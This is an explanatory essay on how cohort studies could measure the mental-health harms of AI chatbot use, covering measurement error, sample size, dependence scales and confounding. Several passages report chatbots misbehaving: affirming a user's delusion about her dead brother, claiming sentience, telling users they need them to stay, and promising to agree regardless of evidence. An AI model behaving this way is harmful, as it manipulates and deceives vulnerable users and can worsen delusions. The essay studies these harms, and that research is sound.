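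People's estimates of their AI use can be too low or too high, so researchers can't correct every answer by the same factor. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected to use AI for 33% of a set of tasks but used it for 47%. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), a study of teachers in Sierra Leone, self-reported use of a chatbot was higher than the logs showed. Errors in the logs may explain part of this difference, because 40% of respondents to the final survey said they had lent their phones to other teachers to use the chatbot, and the logs would have attributed those questions to the phones' owners.

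Researchers can easily improve estimates of use by having participants check their own records. In the questionnaire from *Safety Nudges* (2026), participants look over the past month's chats and estimate how many messages they sent per day. But the highest answer is "More than 20", so someone who sends 25 messages a day falls in the same category as someone who sends 400.

Passive sensing records use on the device, so it does not depend on memory. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) used data from Aura, an app that parents install to monitor their children's devices. Aura records when a child types into an AI app through a special keyboard, and the researchers added network data for ChatGPT. Of 6,488 children aged 4 to 17, 2,072 used an AI app between September 2024 and April 2025. Those users averaged 2.37 minutes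 a day, but the median was 0.18 minutes (about 11 seconds) and the heaviest user averaged nearly three hours. The measure mostly captures typing, so it probably misses much of the time children spend reading replies.

Use is so skewed that the average describes almost nobody, and a handful of children can determine the slope of a regression line. Most of the children classed as users had so little exposure that comparing users with non-users would mainly test the effect of a few seconds of use a day. OpenAI reports a similar problem among adults in a summary of its research on emotional use of ChatGPT. Even among heavy users, only a small group showed a high degree of emotional use, and an average across the platform can hide their experience.

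The same keyboard also records what children type. Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues (2026), in *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots*, had a language model classify the messages of 3,363 young people. They counted in app-days, each covering everything one child typed into one app on one day. On 62% of the app-days, the child used the AI as a tool. Sexual role-play appeared on 15% and romantic role-play on 8%. Many teenagers would probably leave these themes out of a questionnaire. But the researchers could not see the AI's replies, and they could not tell a day without AI use from a day when the child typed with a different keyboard. In a cohort study, a teenager who switched off the keyboard to talk privately would look like one who had stopped using AI.

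Donated chat histories contain both sides of the conversation and can go back years, which is useful when a cohort starts after its members began using AI. Cheng and colleagues collected messages going back to December 2022. However, few people donate. Of the 932 people who started Cheng and colleagues' survey, 139 qualified, and 52 of those completed the study. A history from one company also covers only part of a person's AI use. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) collected ChatGPT histories, but 312 of the 408 eligible donors also used another AI service more than once a month.

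### What measurement error does to the result

Suppose that half of a cohort are light users with an average loneliness score of 40, and the other half are heavy users who average 44. Now suppose that 30% of each half misjudge their use and put themselves in the wrong group, for reasons that have nothing to do with loneliness. The people who call themselves heavy users will average

0.7 × 44 + 0.3 × 40 = 42.8

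and the people who call themselves light users will average 41.2. A difference of 4 points has shrunk to 1.6.

For a continuous measure such as minutes per day, purely random error multiplies the standardised coefficient by *r*, the correlation between reported and true use. If *r* is 0.38, a true coefficient of 0.20 becomes 0.076, and a study needs about seven times as many participants to detect it. This calculation somewhat overstates the problem, because 0.38 is the correlation between reports and logs, and logs also contain errors. Even so, a null result from a cohort that relies on self-reported use is only weak evidence of safety.

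Self-reports may be even less accurate for changes in one person's use over time, which a cohort most needs to measure. *Experience sampling self-reports of social media use have comparable predictive validity* compared adolescents' reports of the minutes they had spent on social media in an hour with digital records. The correlation was 0.44 for differences between people and 0.30 for changes within the same person.

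Error in self-reported use can depend on mood, so a positive finding is not necessarily conservative, as it would be if the error were always random. An essay in Flux by one of the researchers behind the 2021 meta-analysis cites evidence that psychologically distressed people are even worse than others at estimating their use. If distressed people tend to overestimate, a study could find that heavy use goes with distress even when the two are unrelated.

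The adolescents' data fit this worry. Those who reported more social media use had lower well-being (a correlation of −0.28), but recorded use had almost no correlation with well-being (−0.06). Random error in the reports should have weakened their correlation. The digital records may have missed some use, or the teenagers who felt worse may have exaggerated theirs. A larger comparison, *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, tracked the phones of 495 adolescents and found that symptoms such as anxiety and depression were associated with the use they reported for the past year but not with the use their phones recorded. According to *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students*, studies that log screen time typically find little or no correlation with well-being, while most studies that find harm have used self-reports.

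Self-reports can still be useful. In the phone-tracking study, aggression and rule-breaking had about the same association with self-reported use (β = 0.06) as with phone records (β = 0.07). In the experience-sampling study, within-person changes in well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends had tiny correlations with either measure, so using records instead of reports would have changed the conclusion very little. A sensible compromise for a cohort would be to ask all participants about their use, log the use of a random subsample, and check whether lonelier participants misreport differently from the rest.

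### Why existing users make a misleading baseline

Even with perfect logs, a study can underestimate harm if researchers start recording after many of the harmed users have quit. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who begin using an AI companion, 100 become ten points lonelier within two months and the other 900 do not change. By the sixth month, 70 of the lonelier people and 200 of the others have quit. A researcher who then recruits the remaining users will find only 30 who were harmed. The average harm among these 730 users is about 0.4 points, compared with 1 point among everyone who started.

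Even that 0.4 is unlikely to show up in the results. The 30 people are already lonely at the first wave, so the researcher treats their loneliness as the baseline and looks for change after it. If the 70 who quit are still lonely and are counted as non-users, they will raise the comparison group's average loneliness. The companion could then appear harmless or even protective.

In a *new-user design*, researchers enrol people when they start using AI, measure their mental health at or just before that point, and keep following them even if they stop after a week. Epidemiologists use this design to study medicines, for which a prescription marks the start. AI use has no such marker, and beginners are becoming scarce. In the survey *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 92.7% of respondents had used a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Among those who used one at least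 weekly, 55.5% had started more than a year earlier and only 1.5% had started recently. To find 1,000 recent starters, researchers would have to screen about 67,000 regular users. The 7.3% who had never used one are probably unusual by now, so they may be a poor comparison group.

Researchers could instead treat the first month of emotional use as the starting point. Nora had used AI before September, but only then began talking to it for company. To identify that month, a cohort could enrol a large number of ordinary users and ask them every month or two what they use AI for, or get access to their chats. Recruiting people who already have an AI companion would usually miss the start. In the sample of social users from *Self-Expansion Through AI*, people had created their companion an average of 19 months earlier.

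Children are another source of new users. In the data from Maheux and colleagues, 20.5% of children aged 10 to 12 used AI apps, compared with 50.4% of those aged 15 to 17, so researchers who enrolled 11-year-olds could expect many of them to start during the study. The researchers would learn about people who begin in adolescence but might learn little about someone who begins at 29.

Existing users are still useful for studying slow harms because they already have years of exposure, like the doctors who already smoked when Doll's study began. If harm from AI takes four years to appear, beginners recruited in 2026 would not show it until 2030, while people who started in 2022 could show it now. A cohort would benefit from including both groups and analysing them separately, because beginners would reveal early harms and early quitting, and long-standing users harms that continue to grow.

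### When the product changes between waves

An AI product can change a great deal in three years. WildChat, a public collection of conversations that Cheng and colleagues analysed, contains replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For their experiment in 2026, they used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Companies also add features, such as memory of earlier conversations and spoken replies. An assistant that remembers what a user said about her flatmate may affect her differently from one she has to tell again every evening. In a controlled study that OpenAI summarised, people who typed to ChatGPT showed more emotion in their messages, on average, than people who spoke to it.

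Suppose a 2026 model raises its users' loneliness scores by two points and its 2028 successor lowers them by two. A five-year cohort study could find an average effect of zero, which would be wrong for both models. Even if the effect stayed the same for all five years, the result would arrive in 2031, after the company had withdrawn the model that participants started with.

A new model can also change what people use AI for. Cheng and colleagues studied a form of reliance they call using AI as an oracle, in which people ask it to interpret, judge or decide personal matters for them, or to write their words, instead of asking for help working things out. In 95,405 messages from a three-week randomised trial, people given chatbots built to affirm or challenge them used AI as an oracle more than people given a balanced chatbot. In the histories supplied by the 52 donors, the share of such requests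 rose steadily over nearly four years. What people use AI for therefore depends partly on the product, and someone who reports using it for an hour a day at both the first and fifth waves may be using it for different purposes.

Some mechanisms of harm may persist across versions of an assistant. If someone spends her limited free time talking to an assistant instead of phoning her sister, it may not matter much which company made it or whether it has a memory. *Living with AI Companions* proposes that sustained AI companionship lowers well-being by reducing contact with people. If so, a cohort study's findings about reduced contact could still apply to systems that did not exist when the study began.

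This reply is partly right, but the size of the displacement can depend on the system. A model whose replies suggest calling the sister will probably displace less contact than one whose replies encourage Nora to stay. Researchers who want to rely on a lasting mechanism have to measure it by recording time with other people at every wave. They also have to record which systems participants used, to check whether the association holds from one version to the next.

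Another solution is to define exposure by what the AI does. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes eight risky behaviours that software can detect in an AI's replies. Four are claims to have consciousness, emotions, a body or human experiences. In the others, the AI says it needs the user to stay, presents itself as better than human relationships, promises to agree whatever the evidence, or encourages the user to violate someone else's privacy. Nora's exposure could then be the number of times in a month that an assistant told her it would miss her. That count would mean much the same in 2031 as in 2026, whichever model produced the replies.

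Researchers at Microsoft built a two-stage detector for eight behaviours in assistant replies. A classifier that needs little computing power picks out suspicious replies, and a language model checks them. On replies labelled by a person, about 86% of its detections were correct, averaged across the behaviours, and it caught about 76% of the true cases. It flagged 14.9% of replies in conversations from people whose chats showed signs of delusion, but only 1.5% in a broad sample from WildChat. The WildChat figure is puzzling because the two-stage detector should flag only replies that the language model confirms, yet the language model flagged only 0.4% when it judged every reply without the classifier. The rate in ordinary use is therefore uncertain.

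The behaviours also tended to occur in consecutive replies. When the AI had just encouraged attachment, its next reply was about seven times as likely as usual to do so again. A monthly count would be the same for thirty such replies in one night as for one every evening, though the effects may be very different. Role-play also complicates measurement. The language model often flagged physical stage directions in conversations with Replika, but it is not clear whether a user takes "hugs you" as a claim to have a body.

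Nobody has yet shown that these eight behaviours harm people. Akpinar and colleagues chose them partly because they are easy to detect in a single reply, and they call for studies that link such measurements over time to independently assessed outcomes in users. A cohort study could do this if it had participants' conversations as well as their loneliness scores. The conversations would have to come from donated histories or company logs.

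## Which harms a cohort is large enough to detect

A cohort large enough to detect a slight rise in loneliness may be far too small to show anything about suicide attempts. Researchers look for three kinds of harm in AI users: small shifts in average mood or loneliness, dependence in a minority, and rare severe events such as psychosis or a suicide attempt. The table shows roughly how many people a cohort would need to detect each kind if 10% of them had the exposure under study, such as spending an hour a day talking to an AI for company.

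| Harm | Difference to detect | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.1 standard deviations | 4,100 |
| Dependence | 10% of exposed people instead of 5% | 2,100 |
| Severe event | 2 a year per 1,000 exposed people instead of 1 | 23,000, for five years |

The rates of dependence and severe events are invented. Each figure gives researchers an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real and nobody leaves the study. In *Living with AI Companions*, 439 people answered the second survey.

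### Small shifts in an average

For an outcome such as loneliness, the number of people needed is approximately

*N* = 7.85 × (1 − *r*²) / (*d*² × *p* × (1 − *p*))

where *d* is the difference to detect in standard deviations, *p* is the share of people with the exposure, and *r* is the correlation between people's first and last scores. The 7.85 reflects the 5% significance threshold and the 80% chance of detection. With the one-year correlation of 0.73 that Hughes and colleagues cite for loneliness, *N* comes to about 4,100.

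Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. A study of a common exposure needs far fewer. If half the cohort talked to an AI for company, 1,500 people would be enough. The first wave also greatly reduces the number needed, because researchers can adjust for how lonely people already were. A single survey would need about 8,700 people to detect the same difference.

### Dependence and ordinary reliance

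The 2,100 people in the table would be enough only if researchers could tell who is dependent, and existing questionnaires are based on different definitions of dependence. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) compares ten instruments and finds three approaches. Some scales are based on the components of addiction, such as loss of control, withdrawal and harm to other parts of life. Attachment scales measure closeness to the AI or anxiety about the relationship. Reliance scales measure how far people hand over tasks and thinking to the AI. People can score high on one type of scale and low on the others, yet the scales often have similar names.

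The addiction approach seems closest to harm, but its questions can change meaning when researchers adapt them from smartphones or the internet to AI assistants. The invented statements below reflect withdrawal, tolerance and loss of control.

| Statement | Why an office worker might agree | Why a dependent user might agree |
|---|---|---|
| I feel uneasy when I cannot use it | A report is due tomorrow | The evening feels unbearable without it |
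| I use it more than I did six months ago | It has become better at spreadsheets | It takes longer conversations to feel calm |
| I have tried to use it less and failed | Colleagues expect faster work | I go back to it at night after deciding not to |

An office worker who agreed with all three would get the same score as someone who stays up every night with an AI companion. Diel and colleagues warn that scales built on addiction symptoms may confuse emotional with functional dependence in this way, while scales of emotional attachment may not measure signs of dependence at all. The AIDep-22, one of Yan's ten instruments, combines attachment, reliance and loss of control. Many of these scales have high internal consistency, which means that people who agree with one item tend to agree with the rest. Yan points out that this does not show that reliance, attachment and compulsive use are the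 same thing.

A scale that mixes dependence with reliance on AI at work also makes a cohort less sensitive. Suppose that 5% of unexposed and 10% of exposed people are dependent, but the scale also flags 20% of everyone else in each group because they rely on AI at work. The measured rates would then be 24% and 28%. Researchers would need about 10,300 people to detect that difference, instead of the 2,100 needed to detect the true one.

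Some published rates of dependence are so high that they probably include much ordinary use. In one survey that Diel and colleagues summarise, 76% of 1,000 chatbot users had light to moderate dependence. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reports addictive patterns in 32.7% of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, and attributes the variation in such figures to differences in measures, cultures and study designs.

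Vasiliu also describes a cohort of Chinese adolescents in which AI dependence rose from 17.14% to 24.19% within a semester, while the number of participants fell from 5,057 to 3,843. If those percentages refer to everyone who answered at each wave, the number of dependent respondents rose only from about 867 to 930. If none of the adolescents who left had been dependent at the start, 22.6% of those who stayed would have been. The true increase could therefore range from small to very large.

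The word *dependence* has no settled meaning. Vasiliu uses it for psychological reliance that need not involve loss of control, and reserves *addiction* for the more severe state. Yan uses *dependence* only when a person's control is impaired or their functioning is harmed. Neither of the main diagnostic manuals recognises a disorder of AI use, so there is no official definition.

Yan's sense of "dependence" suits a cohort study of harm better, because people can use an AI often or be fond of it without being harmed. Researchers would ask separately whether people have tried and failed to cut down, and whether they have lost sleep, work or time with others because of their use. They would record emotional and practical use separately, and count someone as dependent only if they had both lost control and become impaired. Yan also calls for comparing scores with an independent assessment of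 impairment, which might come from a clinician's interview or a partner's account.

One patient in Vasiliu's review shows why impairment matters more than hours of use. A 50-year-old man created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on his idol, and spent about two hours a day with them. Many people use ChatGPT that much without coming to harm, but his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two sisterly figures and dropped the love themes, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. A cohort study that surveyed participants every six months could miss such an episode unless each questionnaire asked about the whole period since the previous one.

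The definition also has to keep the same meaning over time. Psychologists call this *measurement invariance*, which means that the same score reflects the same state in different groups and at different waves. Yan finds little evidence of it for the existing scales. If more employers build AI into everyday work, more people will truthfully say that they cannot manage without it, and a cohort study could record a large rise in dependence that mostly reflects a change in office software.

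### Severe events: many cases and no rate

The evidence that AI use can contribute to psychosis or suicide comes mainly from individual cases. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned that it could not replace him, but over another sleepless night it told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours later she was admitted to a psychiatric hospital with delusions that she could communicate with her brother.

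Pierre and colleagues read her chats and concluded that ChatGPT had helped the delusions to form. She was also taking a prescribed stimulant, had a history of depression and described herself as prone to magical thinking. The delusions returned three months after she left hospital. By then she had stopped her antipsychotic medication, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep again while travelling. She was still using ChatGPT heavily, but this time the delusions arose largely without its encouragement. We cannot separate these causes using a single case, but it suggests that severe harm can develop quickly, since her first episode began within days of her first use of a chatbot.

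Larger collections of reports describe the problem better but still provide no rate. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports submitted to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that AI has harmed them or someone close to them. Of these reports, 102 clearly described delusions and four described a death by suicide. Among the 64 reports that gave the length of chatbot use, the median was 12 months. That could mean the risk builds up with long use, or simply that many chatbot users have been using them for about a year.

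Morrin and colleagues say that these reports show neither how common such harm is nor whether AI caused it. Even counting the cases was difficult, because paired raters with clinical experience gave the same rating for delusions in only 71% of reports. A third rater settled the disagreements.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. But the study included only histories that showed signs of delusion, so it had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well. If chatbots made such claims just as often to those users, the figure would be little help in identifying what caused the delusions.

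The collections may also count some people more than once. Some of Moore and colleagues' participants came through the Human Line Project, and some had appeared in the press. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found 71 news articles about 36 cases. Suicide was the outcome in 35 of the 61 articles with complete information on severity, but a death covered in ten articles is counted ten times in that figure. Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, list 35 "cases", but only about ten describe people who came to harm. The list includes the patient described by Pierre and colleagues, the studies by Moore and by Chung, several opinion pieces and an experiment from 2005.

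To calculate a rate, researchers need the number of new events and the total time people were at risk. To judge whether AI raises the rate, they also need the rate among similar people who use AI less or not at all. Health records bring researchers closer to a rate because they cover a known number of patients. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The notes for 28 of these people (0.013%) described chatbot use that had worsened a psychosis.

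In Denmark, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched psychiatric records for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT". According to PsyPost, they found 126 patients whose notes mentioned chatbots and judged that 38 might have come to harm, 11 of them through worse delusions. Fortune (2026) reports that they screened nearly 54,000 patients, so the 11 are about 0.02% of those screened.

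The Danish and American percentages are similar, but neither is a rate among AI users. Many of the patients may never have used a chatbot, and doctors rarely record AI use unless something prompts them to ask. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that harmful chatbot use appears increasingly often in the Danish records. More harm, more chatbot use, or more doctors asking about it could each explain the increase.

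OpenAI has by far the most users to draw on. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) recounts that the company estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The company also estimated that 0.15%, or 1.2 million, had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. These figures include people who would have been just as ill without ChatGPT, and the same person may be counted week after week. Bergson and colleagues say that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's 0.07%, but the similarity doesn't corroborate either figure, because one is a share of patients over more than three years and the other is a share of users in one week.

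### Person-years and the rule of three

A cohort can supply the missing denominator, which epidemiologists count in *person-years*. One person followed for a year contributes one person-year, and two people followed for six months each contribute one together. If a severe event happens once per 1,000 person-years, a four-week trial of 981 people, which covers about 75 person-years, should produce 0.08 events on average. A cohort of 10,000 people followed for five years should produce 50.

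If a fifth of the remaining participants leave at the end of each year, the cohort covers

10,000 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.41) ≈ 33,600 person-years

and the expected number of events falls to about 34. If half leave each year, it falls to 19.

Losing participants matters more when a harm is slow to appear. If events began only in the fourth year and everyone stayed, there would be 20 events in the last two years. If a fifth of participants left each year, there would be only nine. The cohort would lose a third of its person-years overall, but more than half of those in the last two years. For an event that can occur within days of first use, the length of follow-up hardly matters, and researchers could follow 50,000 new users for one year instead of 10,000 for five.

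A study with no events still puts an upper limit on the risk. If each of *n* people has a probability *p* of an event, the chance that none of them has one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if researchers see no events among *n* people, they can be 95% confident that the risk is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the *rule of three*.

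If none of 981 people has a psychotic episode in four weeks, the limit is 3/981, or about 0.3%. Over a year that would be 40 per 1,000 people, forty times the invented rate. To lower the limit to 1 per 1,000 person-years, researchers would need 3,000 person-years without an event. The rule applies only to people whose outcomes the researchers know, so those who stop replying do not count towards *n* unless health records show what happened to them.

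Detecting a doubling of risk takes far more people. Suppose the event happens once per 1,000 person-years among unexposed people and twice among exposed people, who make up 10% of the cohort. The exposed group will then have two of every 11 events, or 18%, compared with 10% if the exposure had no effect. To tell 18% from 10% reliably, researchers need about 125 events. At 1.1 events per 1,000 person-years across the whole cohort, they would need about 114,000 person-years of follow-up. That is nearly 23,000 people for five years if everyone stays, or 34,000 if a fifth leave each year.

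If the risk doubled, the cohort of 10,000 with the same losses would have about seven events in the exposed group, compared with three or four if there were no effect. The study would probably miss the doubling but would have a good chance of detecting a tripling.

### When an average of zero hides harm

The average change in a cohort can be zero even when some people have become much worse. Suppose 1,000 people start using an AI assistant. Over the next year, 20 get ten points worse on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, 200 get one point better, and 780 do not change. The average change is zero, but those 20 people may have gone from a score of 4, below the threshold for mild depression, to 14, at the top of the moderate range. A larger cohort would only give a more precise estimate of that zero average.

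Researchers can instead count how many people get worse by at least five points, the threshold for a clinically important change in the refugee trial protocol. Scores fluctuate, so some people will get that much worse whether or not they are exposed. If 5% of unexposed people and 7% of exposed people did, a cohort with 10% exposed would need about 11,600 people to detect the difference. A cohort that large is difficult but possible, and researchers would not need to know in advance who is vulnerable.

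Finding out who is vulnerable takes still more people. Researchers need to test the difference between the effect in the vulnerable group and the effect in everyone else. Often they test each group separately instead, and conclude that the vulnerable are more at risk because only their effect is significant. The difference is much less certain than either the overall effect or the effect in the larger group. Detecting it takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size if the vulnerable make up half the cohort, and about eleven times as many if they make up a tenth. With a tenth, the cohort needed to study loneliness grows from the 4,100 people in the first table to about 45,000.

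Testing many subgroups in a smaller cohort would save money, but it makes chance findings more likely, as with the seven purposes in the Japanese cohort. With 20 subgroups, the probability of at least one chance finding would be 64%. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing a few subgroups before they see the results. The case reports can guide that choice because they point to sleep loss, stimulant use and earlier mental illness.

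A cohort can also be smaller if it recruits people at high risk. If severe events were ten times as common among them, the cohort could detect a doubling with about 11,400 person-years, or some 2,300 people followed for five years. But recruiting only people who have already had a psychotic episode would miss many cases. In the Vanderbilt records, 17 of the 28 affected patients were in their first episode. Most had previously received psychiatric medication or outpatient treatment, so recruiting from psychiatric clinics more generally might have reached them. Many people in such a cohort would become psychotic whether or not they used AI, and some might use it more because they were already becoming ill.

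## Confounding: people who use AI heavily differ from those who do not

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people are lonely, and that 40% of the lonely people and 20% of the rest use an AI companion. Over the next year, 30% of the lonely people and 10% of the rest become depressed, whether or not they use the companion.

| | Users | Users who become depressed | Non-users | Non-users who become depressed |
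|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 120 | 36 (30%) | 180 | 54 (30%) |
| Not lonely | 140 | 14 (10%) | 560 | 56 (10%) |
| Everyone | 260 | 50 (19.2%) | 740 | 110 (14.9%) |

In this example, the companion has no effect on anyone, yet 19.2% of users become depressed, compared with 14.9% of non-users, because 46% of users were lonely to begin with and only 24% of non-users were. The odds ratio is 1.36, slightly higher than the 1.3 found among daily AI users in the American survey of depression.

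If researchers compare lonely users with lonely non-users, and do the same for everyone else, the gap disappears. But this comparison is only as good as their measure of loneliness. Suppose a quarter of lonely users and a quarter of lonely non-users say on the questionnaire that they are not lonely. Among everyone who gives that answer, 13.5% of users and 11.5% of non-users will become depressed, so the companion will again look slightly harmful.

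### Matching, regression and weighting

Comparing people within groups is easy with one yes-or-no factor, but ten such factors produce 1,024 groups, many of them nearly empty. Researchers therefore usually rely on matching, regression or weighting.

In *matching*, researchers pair each user with a similar non-user. In the example, they would pick 120 lonely non-users and 140 others. Of these, 36 + 14 = 50 would become depressed, which is 19.2%, the same as among the users. To match on many factors at once, researchers often calculate a *propensity score*, the probability that a person with given characteristics is a user. Here it is 0.4 for lonely people and 0.2 for the rest.

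In *regression*, researchers fit an equation to everyone's data. For the example it would be

risk of depression = 0.10 + 0.20 × lonely + *b* × user

where "lonely" and "user" are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The best fit is *b* = 0. Regression copes with many factors and with scores that run from 20 to 80, but the researchers have to get the shape of the equation right. If the risk of depression climbs steeply only among the very loneliest, a straight line will leave some of the confounding in place.

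*Weighting* means counting some participants more than others, so that the people analysed resemble the group one wants to know about. To remove confounding, researchers weight each person by one divided by the probability of the exposure that person actually had. A lonely user counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 people and any other user as 1/0.2 = 5. A lonely non-user counts as 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 people and any other non-user as 1/0.8 = 1.25. Each side then adds up to 300 lonely people and 700 others, just like the full thousand. The numbers who become depressed are

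users: 36 × 2.5 + 14 × 5 = 160

non-users: 54 × 1.67 + 56 × 1.25 ≈ 160

or 16% on each side. The method becomes unstable when some kinds of people hardly ever have the exposure. If only 1% of retired people used the companion, each retired user would count as 100 people, and one unusual pensioner could change the result. If no retired people used it, there would be nobody to weight.

None of these methods can correct for a factor that nobody recorded. *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies, points out that even the more advanced techniques assume there is no unmeasured confounding, which is often untrue in practice.

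### Which factors to adjust for

Adjusting for everything in the questionnaire can make the estimate worse. *Principles of confounder selection* proposes adjusting for whatever causes the exposure, the outcome or both, with two amendments. Inoue, Sakamaki and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies*, recommend the same rule and specify that the factors should precede the exposure.

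One amendment is not to adjust for anything that affects the outcome only through the exposure. Suppose some employers give their staff free ChatGPT subscriptions, more or less at random, and the subscriptions could affect depression only by making people use AI more. Adjusting for the subscriptions would remove variation in AI use that is unrelated to people's state of mind. The remaining variation would depend more heavily on loneliness and other confounders, so any bias from unmeasured confounders would grow.

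The other amendment is to include stand-ins for unmeasured confounders. If researchers never asked Nora whether her flatmate had moved out, her household size would partly reflect the flatmate's departure.

Adjusting for a consequence of AI use is a more serious mistake. Suppose that half of another 1,000 people, none of them lonely at first, start using a companion. This time the companion does harm, and 40% of users become lonely, compared with 20% of non-users. As before, 30% of lonely people and 10% of the rest then become depressed. That makes 18% of users and 14% of non-users, and the companion caused the whole difference. But if researchers compare lonely users with lonely non-users, they will find that 30% of each group are depressed. Among people who are not lonely, they will find 10% in each group. They would wrongly conclude that the companion was harmless, because it causes depression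 by making people lonely and they had adjusted for loneliness. A factor through which a cause produces its effect is called a *mediator*.

The two invented datasets look much alike, but adjusting for loneliness gives the right answer only in the one where loneliness came before companion use. Inoue and colleagues call this the "confounder-mediator dilemma". They note that when the order is unclear, researchers are sometimes advised to report results both with and without the adjustment.

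A cohort study that measures loneliness before people start using AI avoids the dilemma, but one that recruits existing users faces it even at its first wave. Inoue and colleagues describe the same difficulty in research on whether education slows cognitive decline. Schooling has already affected people's thinking by the time researchers first test it in adulthood, so adjusting for that first test can bias the result. Nora's first loneliness score, 38, was recorded before her evening conversations began, so it is safe to adjust for when studying them. If she had joined a year later, her first score would have been 47, which might already have been partly due to the assistant.

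Adjustment can even create an association between two unrelated things. Suppose that some people start therapy because an AI assistant suggested it and others because they are depressed. A researcher who adjusts for therapy by looking only at people in therapy will find that those who don't use AI are more often depressed, since they didn't start because of an assistant's suggestion. AI use will then seem to protect against depression. Therapy in this example is a *collider*, a factor that two others both affect, and epidemiologists avoid adjusting for colliders.

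### A survey of 20,847 Americans

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* shows how much statistical adjustment can do about confounding in real data. In April and May 2025, Roy Perlis and his colleagues asked members of online survey panels in all 50 states how often they used AI and gave them the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. About 10% used AI at least once a day.

People who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.62), and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher (0.35 to 1.37). Both differences are much smaller than the five points that would matter clinically, and the heaviest users scored no higher than those who used it once a day. Daily users' odds of at least moderate depression were 1.29 times those of everyone else (1.15 to 1.46). This ratio was highest among people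 aged 45 to 64, at 1.54.

The researchers adjusted for age, gender, education, income, race and ethnicity, and whether people lived in a city, a suburb or the countryside. Daily users were younger and more often men, and 34% of them had household incomes of at least $100,000, compared with 18% of other people. But the adjustment made little difference. Without it, 32.0% of daily users and 25.9% of the others scored 10 or more, an odds ratio of about 1.35.

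Perlis and his colleagues also tested whether daily AI users were simply people who spend a lot of time online. How often people used AI was unrelated to how often they used social media, and adding social media use to the model did not change the result. When they separated kinds of use, personal use was associated with more depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not. This finding is equally consistent with personal conversations causing harm and with unhappy people having more of them.

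The study did not adjust for the factors most likely to matter. It left out earlier psychiatric diagnoses, as the researchers acknowledge, and loneliness. David Ellis, a professor of behavioural science, suggested social isolation as a possible third variable in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use*.

Other surveys show that some people who use AI heavily differ in these ways. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* found that American adults with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for mental health support. People who had been in counselling were also more likely to use it this way. *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* surveyed 952 people about distress from experiences that resemble psychosis. Those who had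 used generative AI had about the same distress scores as those who never had. But people who used it several times a day or more scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than less frequent users.

These studies also surveyed people only once, so AI use may have caused some of the distress, but loneliness and low mood may also increase AI use over time. Either way, income and education are poor substitutes for a person's psychiatric history.

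### The trial that nobody ran

Perlis and his colleagues then tried to answer the causal question with a *target trial emulation*, a framework that *Implementation of the trial emulation approach in medical research* traces to Hernán and Robins in 2016. Researchers define a causal question, write the protocol for the randomised trial they would ideally run, and then explain how they will reproduce each part of it with the observational data they have.

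The protocol requires researchers to decide when follow-up begins. In a trial, people qualify, receive their assignment and enter follow-up at almost the same moment. With observational data, researchers have to choose that moment afterwards, and they often choose badly. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 200 observational drug studies that found at least one avoidable bias of this kind in over 75% of them.

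These errors can reverse a conclusion. One of the early studies that made hormone replacement therapy look good for the heart had compared existing users with non-users. Hansford and colleagues report that other researchers reanalysed its data by comparing women who started hormones with women who didn't, and found an increased risk similar to that in the later randomised trial. Confounding has received much of the blame for the failure of the early hormone studies, but this reanalysis suggests that the choice of starting point for follow-up was also a substantial cause.

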